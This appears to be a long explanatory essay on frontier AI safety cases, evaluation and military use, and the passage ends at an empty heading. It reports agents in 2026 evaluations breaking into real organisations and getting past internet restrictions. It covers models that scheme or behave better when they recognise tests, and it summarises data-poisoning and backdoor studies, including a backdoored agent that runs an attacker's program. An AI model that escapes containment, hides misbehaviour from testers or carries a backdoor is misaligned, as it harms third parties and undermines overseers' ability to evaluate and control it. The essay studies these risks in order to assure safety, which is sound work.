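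OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents (copies of a model that act on their own) had probably carried it out. METR, the outside evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

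On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS. Its simulator tests left out the sensor fault, so they could not show how the fault would affect a crew. A developer that scores how well a model attacks a simulated network does not learn whether the model can get out of the simulation, unless someone tests that separately. An assessor who asked for evidence that the test environment was sealed might have found the gap. In OpenAI's case, the organisation that was broken into was the first to report it.

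The comparison has limits. Boeing had a 2012 result that contradicted its assumption, and four of the FAA's representatives knew about it. Nothing comparable has come out about OpenAI or Anthropic. Their failure may have been an ordinary oversight, without any pressure on staff to stay quiet.

### Pauses as self-correction

The developers' defenders can point to the pauses that followed. OpenAI says it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic did this six months after dropping its promise to pause, so a company may still stop without such a promise.

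The AI developers' response to incidents compares well with the handling of the Boeing 737 MAX. The developers stopped some of their work after incidents that had killed no one, even though this put them at some disadvantage. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive about pilots' procedures but let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The developers also published more about their failures than Boeing did about MCAS before the crashes.

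Later events are less reassuring. On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The September incident means that the corrections made in August had not kept every agent contained, though it can also be read as a success because OpenAI caught the problem itself and held back a product.

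Pauses are also weak evidence of how a company handles failures that outsiders don't notice. A company that stops work after a victim goes public shows that it responds to exposure. Outsiders would need access to its internal reports to learn whether it would respond as well to a warning that only its staff had seen. Investigators learned about the 10-second test at Boeing through such access.

The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Boeing was also confident in the MAX, and people expected a quick software fix to return it to service in 2019. But the FAA kept it grounded, and 18 months later investigators were still finding new safety problems.

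## How frontier AI safety researchers answer the critique

Frontier AI safety researchers have mostly made arguments that bear on the critics' claims without replying to them directly. Buhl and colleagues wrote about safety cases in 2024, before Khlaaf and Myers West's paper appeared, and in its 2026 statements OpenAI was responding mainly to its own incidents. Even Feakins and colleagues, who make a related criticism, don't cite Khlaaf. The closest the two sides have come to an exchange is over the BIG Argument, a template for AI safety cases that York researchers published in March 2025 and that Khlaaf and Myers West criticised the following month.

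### Systems that don't fit the established methods

A system is easiest to assure when engineers have a specification for it, know how it fails, and can expect it to behave the same way in tests as in use. A frontier model meets none of these conditions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, and attributes this to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. Anthropic, in its sketches of safety case arguments, thought it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically.

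Khlaaf accepts part of this, since she wrote in 2023 that nobody can assign failure rates to a learned model's novel faults. The problem with tests is harder to find in older industries, because a valve behaves no better when an inspector is watching. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of real tasks, but in only 0.01% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see it break the rules at a rate of

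0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 0.11%, a ninth of the true rate.

Feakins and colleagues reject the argument from novelty as a general excuse. They agree that some techniques will transfer badly. Formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, are already hard to apply to fairly modest software. But a developer doesn't need to understand a model's weights to keep a hazard log or name the person who accepts a risk.

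The argument also doesn't justify releasing the model. If nobody can predict how a model will fail, a safety engineer would conclude that nobody has yet shown it to be safe. A developer who wants to release it anyway needs a further reason, such as Anthropic's claim that pausing while other developers continue could leave the world less safe.

### Company frameworks as a first step

Defenders of the developers can also say that no safety standard existed for these models, so the companies had to start without one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. METR expected developers to revise the policies as they learned more about the risks.

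Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, called the frameworks "a significant step" and the first of their kind that major AI companies had shared with the public. She also found six problems with how they measured risk, including numerical thresholds without a rigorous justification, the limits of red-teaming, and the lack of any way to hold a developer accountable for rating a dangerous model as safe. She wanted developers to revise the frameworks or add others. Although she welcomed the frameworks, she had reached several of the critics' conclusions seven months before Khlaaf and Myers West's paper.

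The other half of this answer is that governments can turn voluntary promises into binding rules, as California and the European Union have begun to do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

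Critics can object that developers could have built on earlier work instead of choosing capability thresholds. In 2022, a year before the first framework, OpenAI staff had assessed Codex using likelihood grades from a US military standard.

Hardening the frameworks would also preserve their flaws. A law based on capabilities could require every developer to test for hacking ability without setting how many successful attacks are too many. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work and sets no tolerable rate of accidents. A first step should also lead to firmer commitments, but Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The answer explains well why the 2023 frameworks were thin, but it is less convincing as a defence of the same gaps three years later.

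### Four types of argument for a model's safety

The researchers who are adapting safety cases have the most detailed answer. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (March 2024), sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Measures around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one.
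- The model could cause a catastrophe but is trustworthy enough not to.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

They expected developers to need the later types as models became more capable, and in cybersecurity that has happened. Once OpenAI confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to help with a serious attack. Evidence for the later types is harder to get. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

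Clymer and colleagues counted only harm that reached billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The York group argues that if a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches the billions, engineers would have to ignore it while it was still easy to fix. In safety engineering, they would record the goal in the hazard log at once and rate its severity.

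Buhl and colleagues describe three ways a safety case could complement a framework. The developer could use the safety case to document that it followed the framework for a particular system. The framework could also leave some requirements open, for example that safeguards be "sufficient", and the developer could argue in the safety case that its safeguards meet them. Writing a safety case would also force the developer to defend assumptions that the framework leaves unstated, such as that a model scoring below a threshold is safe enough.

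This last use would answer much of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about capability thresholds, because the developer would have to connect the threshold to a level of harm. The second use could make matters worse, because a company with open-ended requirements can easily convince itself that it has met them if the reviewer is internal, which Buhl and colleagues allow.

### The British programme and the problem of confidence

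The UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers and their collaborators have since written several sketches that describe what a safety case would have to contain, without claiming that any real model meets those requirements.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) connects red-teaming results to a level of risk. A hypothetical developer hires people to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then estimates how many would-be criminals that effort would deter. The critics complained that without such a link, a successful jailbreak is little evidence of harm. The deterrence estimate is still a guess, but readers can see it and dispute it.

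Another sketch is about a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. The developer trains it through debates in which a second AI system points out flaws in its answers. The safety case depends on four claims: the model is good at debating, a good debater is mostly honest, the model stays honest in use, and the company can tolerate the errors that remain. The last claim resembles the approach of Bloomfield and Rushby, who design systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail.

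Feakins and colleagues at York note that none of the work they surveyed on safety cases for frontier AI had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly. They also disagree with Hilton and colleagues at the institute, who imply that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. The York group thinks these arguments matter more as systems become more capable. Events in 2026 support this view, since Anthropic's most capable models broke into real organisations after people misconfigured the tests.

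In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025), Barrett and colleagues examined how sure a reader can be of a safety case's conclusion. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop, to the inability argument about cyberattacks. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so improved the safety case. To make the estimates repeatable, they had language models act as an expert panel and judge how likely each basic claim was to be true. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

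The question matters most when a developer claims a very low risk. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, and a reviewer is 90% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, she thinks the chance could be one in 1,000. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all the remaining risk comes from her doubt about the argument, so better test results within the argument would hardly help. Anthropic's sketches treat a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal conclusion of a safety case. The researchers therefore share the critics' aim of a stated limit, but are a long way from being able to show that a model meets one.

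### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Some researchers doubt that safety cases are worth adapting. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt argues that it would be bad for people's reasoning if companies published only safety cases. He would rather each company publish a risk report, which compiles the evidence on how much catastrophic risk the company poses now and in the near future.

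Greenblatt expects that an emphasis on safety cases would lead developers to write bad ones and make their employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He also thinks nobody would take strong action merely because a safety case was poor. He still thinks a developer could include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it, and that the developer should say so when it can no longer argue convincingly that its models are very safe.

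The York group replies that Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case, because established practice is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This only partly answers him, because he predicts that developers will make safety cases badly, as the writers of the Nimrod safety case did.

Anthropic has since chosen Risk Reports, while OpenAI has chosen safety cases. But Anthropic's August report also sets out an argument in numbered claims, which is close to the mixture Greenblatt would accept, so comparing the two companies can't clearly test his view.

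### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In its September post, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover the model's training, containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.

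OpenAI's procedure partly addresses the bias that worries Greenblatt. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a team member who did not write the safety case must write a dissent that looks for gaps and separately estimates the risk. The team running the training must respond. The safety case then goes to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. New information that undermines the safety case, such as the discovery of a security flaw, also triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

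A safety engineer would recognise much of this. The automatic pause is a safety function, like the valve at the chemical plant, and the safety case stays open to revision. But all three people with a veto work for the company, so they aren't an independent organisation. OpenAI does want auditors to have enough access to check the safety case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels that would block a run. Such a level could limit the error in the earlier calculation, where a model recognised 90% of its tests. But it would limit a warning sign, and someone would still have to say how much harm that limit is supposed to prevent.

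thezvi thinks the full list would put developers far ahead of where they are, but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That fits established practice, in which airlines report near misses as well as crashes.

The dissent works only if its writer can be frank. At about the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals would leave their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had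 broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right.

### The BIG Argument and the missing limit

Safety engineers at York were extending their methods to AI while AI researchers were borrowing from safety engineering. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (March 2025), Habli and colleagues propose a single safety-case structure for all AI systems, from narrow classifiers to products built on frontier models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical evidence to the social setting, and a grounded one keeps long-standing principles of safety engineering, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk.

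For the hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records, such an argument would cover the model's omission rate, how surgeons use the summaries, and any dangerous behaviour the model acquired in its general training. It therefore answers the criticism that AI safety cases cover the model but not the system around it.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that the BIG Argument lacks concrete thresholds. The York researchers could reply that a template has to leave them blank. The chemical plant's threshold came from its regulator, and the hospital's could come from health authorities. That reply is reasonable where such an authority exists, but no public body has set a limit on catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A developer who fills in the template therefore has to choose the threshold, so the critics' complaint about legitimacy still applies.

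In the later York paper, Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle eases the problem, because it lets the risk owner stop reducing a risk once the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

But that principle also fails if the harm is infinite. No cost of preventing an infinite harm can be disproportionate, so the risk owner would never be allowed to stop reducing the risk. Chances of one in 1,000 and one in a billion would also count as equally bad, because either one multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite. A limit on the probability, such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million a year, avoids both problems. Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for thresholds is therefore better justified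 for catastrophic risks than the York group's answer suggests.

### One branch of the York diagram

Feakins and colleagues also diagrammed an argument of their own in Goal Structuring Notation, which runs from a claim at the top, through smaller claims, down to evidence. The notation is common in established industries. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases that used it. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

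On the deception branch, the developer has to show that it controls the event during development, at deployment and afterwards. The group drew its evidence from published research. Sorted by stage, the relevant works could support the branch roughly like this:

| Stage | What the developer must show | Research that could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training has not produced a model that hides its goals | A training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1% | The rate when the model does not recognise a test |
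| Deployment | The finished model does not deceive people | Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models | How often the audit overlooks deception |
| After deployment | Someone will notice deception in use | Early research on monitoring for deceptive alignment | Results from real use, and a named person who must act on them |

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The result in the first row comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, and it is the best-supported figure in this branch of the argument. The method reduced risk by a factor of at least 10, the minimum for SIL 1, whereas the chemical plant's valve had to reduce risk by a factor of 5,000.

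The plant's engineers also knew how often the valve had to work, but nobody knows how often real use gives a model an occasion to scheme. Suppose people give a model 10 million tasks a day, and it schemes on 0.5% of those occasions. If 1 task in 10,000 offers an occasion, the model schemes five times a day. If only 1 in a million does, it schemes about once every 20 days. The developer would still have to estimate how many of those episodes could end in catastrophe.

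The two branches also don't fully support the top claim. The York group says they are only two of many possible hazardous events, so a developer could prove both branches and still not have excluded a catastrophe. The developer would also have to show that its list was complete. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which also rely on listing the risks. "Catastrophic impact" also has no stated tolerable frequency, the same fault that Khlaaf and Myers West found in the BIG Argument.

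The group presents the diagram as an illustration and hopes that drawing one will help developers find such gaps. The notation has symbols for unfinished claims and for the author's confidence in each one. The diagram succeeds in showing gaps, because a reader can point to the exact place where a number or a name is missing.

Apollo Research may soon provide some of the missing evidence. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. These claims correspond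 closely to the deception branch, and the first addresses a question Hilton and colleagues left open.

thezvi adds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

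## Web-scale training data as an argument against military use

An outside assessor could spend four months inside an AI company and still not find out who wrote the web pages that its models learned from. Developers train general-purpose models largely on text that automatic programs, called crawlers, have copied from the open web. Nobody has full data provenance for this material, meaning a record of where it came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that this makes commercial models a risky foundation for military systems. (Meredith Whittaker works at Signal, the messaging service.) They make three separate claims:

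- Anyone can put text on the open web, so an enemy can tamper with the training data. A military system built on the model then inherits a supply chain that nobody controls.
- Commercial models have learned from personal data, which armed forces can use for surveillance and targeting. Their adversaries can do the same.
- Military and commercial models share components, so an attack that works on one may carry over to the other.

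They conclude that governments may need to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models. They ask policymakers to assess whether military-only models are feasible and would be more accurate, but concede that such models would still make mistakes and could leak training data through their answers.

### How much poison a model needs

Planting harmful examples in training data is called poisoning. Researchers had long studied its effects while assuming that an attacker could insert the examples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten datasets, mostly of images with captions. These datasets were lists of web addresses, so the pictures at those addresses could change after the makers had compiled the lists. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

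The team replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images in a private copy of one dataset, without planting anything online. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The team also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks, which confirm that a picture hasn't changed since the makers collected it but can't detect a picture that was already harmful when collected.

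*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents for large models as for small ones, even though larger models learn from more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to give each model a backdoor, a hidden response that in this case made it produce gibberish whenever it met a certain phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents to match the smallest. The 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

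Whether planted text reaches a model is a separate matter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they simulated planted comments on those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of these then passed the quality filters:

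0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000. The simulation left out moderators, who would presumably delete some of the comments.

The most worrying result for military users came in October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models to operate a computer as agents, and the backdoor survived even though this later training used only clean data. When a request contained an ordinary file path that included a certain company's name, the largest agent tried to download and run an attacker's program in 92.7% of cases.

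The researchers counted a case as a success for the attacker if the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts. An agent with only an 8% chance of doing so on each attempt would score about 93% by that measure, but an agent in daily use does get many attempts.

### From laboratory models to fielded systems

These experiments support the tampering claim much better than the evidence from 2024 did, because Hu and colleagues traced the poison from web text to an agent's actions. But they don't show that anyone has poisoned a fielded military system, or how likely that is. The researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

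The 250-document figure also applies to a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The 92.7% result took about 500,000 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone who relied on comments would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into the training data. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent obeyed in 1.4% of cases. Hu's team did not test the file path with so few documents.

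The studies also disagree on what happens as models grow. The backdoor in Hu's agents became stronger with size. Graf's team taught models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and clean training removed more of this bias from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and one ten times its size kept less than 15%. Perhaps clean training corrects a general opinion more easily than a response to a cue that never appears in the clean data. Nobody has tested this explanation on a model as large as armed forces would buy.

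An attacker targeting a particular army would also have to guess, perhaps years ahead, which model it would choose and what words its staff would type. Using a file path as the trigger makes this easier, because the organisation's own computers supply it. A safety engineer would therefore treat poisoning as a credible hazard whose likelihood nobody can yet estimate.

### Personal data in surveillance and targeting

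Khlaaf and colleagues complain that policymakers worry about AI helping to build biological or nuclear weapons and neglect its military uses in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), even though these uses already kill people. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that relied on personal data to select targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model.

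The critics' examples of commercial models are weaker. One is a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. In the other, someone connected face recognition to a general-purpose model and worked out strangers' names and jobs. In both cases, the user supplied the information when using the model, so removing personal data from the training text would not have prevented either.

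The danger that does depend on training data is that a model may repeat what it has memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers recovered entire books, almost word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But models memorise only part of their training data, and a popular book probably appears on the web far more often than a private person's address. The experiment shows that extraction can work, but it doesn't show how much a spy could learn about a given soldier.

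Khlaaf's team also identifies a gap in the law. A 2024 US executive order restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to certain countries, but not sales of models trained on such data. A company barred from selling a list of addresses could still sell access to a model that had memorised some of them. Extending the restriction to models would close that gap, but it would not stop an analyst from pasting 10,000 phone records into a model trained without personal data.

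### Attacks that carry over

If a defence ministry adapts a commercial model that anyone can download, an enemy can download the same model, try a million inputs in private, and keep the few that make it ignore its instructions. Some of these may also work on the ministry's version. Khlaaf's team cites research in which such attacks transferred between models, and argues that an enemy could therefore bypass whatever safeguards the ministry had added.

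The poisoning results also show that an attack on a base model can carry over to systems built on it, as Hu's backdoor did when it passed to an agent. It is harder to say how often this would happen with a model that a ministry has heavily modified. Khlaaf's team goes too far in claiming that debates about publishing a model's weights are futile because attackers can extract a model by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies they cite, recovered only part of a model, which is much less useful to an attacker than the whole.

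Sharing components also has a benefit, because thousands of outsiders look for weaknesses in a popular commercial model and its developer can fix what they report. Keeping a military model secret would limit how many attackers could practise on it, but fewer people would be looking for its flaws.

### Provenance rules for parts and code

Armed forces already trace many of the things they buy. American defence contracts have long included a clause requiring contractors to buy electronic parts from the original maker or its authorised suppliers where possible. Contractors must inspect and test any part they can't trace. For software, the nearest equivalent is a bill of materials, which lists a program's components and their versions.

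A developer could keep a similar record for training data, with the web address, date and digital fingerprint of each document. If someone later found a poisoned document on a website, the developer could look up which models it had trained on that document. But the record would not show whether the writer was honest. Unlike a chip maker, someone who comments on a website may have no contract or reputation to lose by being dishonest.

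Armed forces don't fully control their software either, since much of it includes open-source code by people they have never met. But an engineer who distrusts some code can read and replace it, whereas nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Testing is also less reliable for models. Hu's largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and they behaved normally on ordinary requests. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to suspect them. The case for provenance is therefore stronger for models than for most software, even though provenance can achieve less.

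### The compute threshold two years later

Khlaaf and colleagues want rules about data partly because they think rules about computing power don't address the danger. When they wrote in October 2024, the main American rule about computing power was a 2023 executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no existing model passed this threshold, so the order effectively exempted current military uses.

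That claim is out of date. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above the threshold, and later flagship models have very probably passed it too, though developers rarely publish the figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

Their underlying objection has aged better. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. The largest model in Hu's experiment therefore needed about

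6 × 4 billion × 100 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹

operations, roughly 40,000 times fewer than the threshold. A regulator who looked only at models above 10²⁶ would never have examined it.

### Filters, vetted data and isolated networks

Developers can reply that they don't train their models on raw web pages. According to Graf's figures, their filters already remove most comment pages, and the same study found that text in online advertisements almost never reaches the training data. But a filter has to be extremely good if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough. Suppose an attacker gets 25,000 of them into the crawl and the filter catches 99%. The remaining 250 would still have been enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The filter would make the attacker write a hundred times as many documents, which is a real obstacle, though perhaps a small one for a government.

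A ministry could also fine-tune a commercial model on data it has vetted, but the evidence that this would disable a backdoor is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean human preference data disabled a backdoor that researchers had planted during earlier fine-tuning. In Hu's experiment, a similar stage of training made almost no difference. A buyer can't tell in advance which result to expect. If the ministry fine-tunes on secret documents, the model may also memorise them.

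Running the model on an isolated network solves some of these problems. Craig Martell, then at the Pentagon's digital and AI office, warned that typing something into a public AI tool is like publishing it. A copy on the ministry's own computers avoids this and keeps outsiders from querying the model. On such a network, Hu's agent would also have failed to download the attacker's program. But isolation doesn't remove a backdoor already in the weights, and a backdoor that makes the model leave something out of a report would work without an outside connection.

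Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. A guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend could block any command not on an approved list. This suits an agent that manages files much better than one that summarizes intelligence, because if a model slightly plays down one unit's movements, the bias may not be visible in any single summary.

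### Models trained only on controlled data

The most thorough defence against tampering is to train a model only on documents whose origin the ministry knows, but the amount of text required makes this difficult. Carlini's team cites an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, or about 8 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, 300,000 people would need a working year to read them. A ministry would have to trust whole sources, such as its own archives and licensed books, instead of checking each document.

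A model trained on less text would probably contain less information and handle unfamiliar requests worse. No one seems to have published a measurement of this loss for military tasks. It should be smallest for narrow jobs. A model that only translates radio messages doesn't need training text about cooking or medieval history, and Khlaaf's team cites reports that smaller models built for one task can outperform general ones at it.

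Controlled data would not end the risk of tampering either. Khlaaf's team worries about the people who label data and rate a model's answers, and people would handle a military dataset too. Souly's team found that during fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so one dishonest employee might be enough to compromise a model. But the ministry would know who its employees were and could check what each had added.

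The case for insulation is therefore strongest where an answer corrupted by poisoned data could kill someone and nobody can check it independently. For an agent that sorts supply orders and can run only approved commands, a commercial model with good safeguards may carry less risk than a weaker model that few outsiders have tested.

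## Whether general-purpose models are fit for safety-critical and military use

A model trained entirely on vetted documents could still be bad at its military job. Khlaaf and Myers West see in general-purpose models a "clear lack of fitness for warfighting activities". Their argument, which also applies to other safety-critical work, runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a use requires evidence that the system is fit for that particular purpose.
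2. General benchmarks don't supply this evidence.
3. The models fail often, and in ways unlike human failures.
4. No accepted method puts a limit on these failures.
5. Therefore nobody should use the models for such work.

Khlaaf and Myers West state the conclusion less bluntly. They want armed forces to hold the models to existing military standards, which they expect many AI systems to fail.

The argument conflates two criticisms. A model is "not shown fit" if the evidence for its intended use is missing, which more testing can supply. It is "shown unfit" if tests find that it fails more often than the use can tolerate, in which case it needs a new design or a less demanding use.

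### TEVV and MIL-STD-882E

Suppose an army wants a model to translate intercepted radio messages from Arabic. In verification, testers check the model against its specification, such as whether it keeps every place name and every "not". In validation, analysts use it on real traffic, with static, slang and several dialects, to see whether they reach the right conclusions. A model could pass verification on clean text and fail validation. Military field tests usually progress from war games and simulations to exercises with live forces, and testing continues after the system enters service. A high score on general puzzles can't replace these tests, so the second premise is sound.

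The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, classifies hazards on a grid of severity and likelihood, which the Codex team borrowed. It also classifies software by how much control it has. At one extreme, the program acts before anyone can intervene. Programs with less control leave people time to step in or only inform their decisions, and some have no effect on safety. Developers must do more analysis and testing as control and possible harm increase. For the most critical software, they must analyse the code itself, which would reveal little about a trained model.

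A program can also have more control in practice than its safety documents describe. If an officer approves every target the software suggests, the software is effectively choosing the targets, even though the documents call its output advice.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the limit on failures is 1 in 5,000, as for the valve at the chemical plant. If a model's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, its chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at

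*n* ≈ 15,000

Testers need about 15,000 consecutive tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. If one test fails, they need about 23,700 in total.

Showing that a model is unfit takes far less testing than showing that it is fit. If the model fails 3 of the first 100 tests, the testers can stop, because a model that met the limit would fail that many less than once in 700,000 sets of 100 tests.

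The 15,000 tests must also be independent and representative. If the testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 150 times, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, which is enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Representative tests are especially hard to write for war, because the enemy tries to create unfamiliar conditions. If a model fails 1 time in 100,000 in familiar conditions and 1 time in 10 in unfamiliar ones, it has an 86% chance of passing 15,000 familiar tests without a failure. But if 5% of wartime cases are unfamiliar, it will fail about 1 time in 200 in the war, which is 25 times the limit.

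Real battlefield data would help with testing. Britain gained access to Ukraine's in August 2026, under a partnership that *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes as a way to train British military AI. Developers could also use the data to test models if they kept some of it out of training.

Frequent new versions are another obstacle to testing. Britain's defence chief wants the armed forces to exploit new models every six months or sooner, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. At 100 realistic tests a day, 15,000 tests take five months, so a model could be close to being replaced by the time it passed.

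The fourth premise is therefore too strong for undemanding uses, though it is much closer to the truth where a mistake could kill someone. Running about 300 tests is feasible, and if the model passes them all, they can show that it fails less than 1 time in 100, which may be enough for office work.

### From paperwork to targeting

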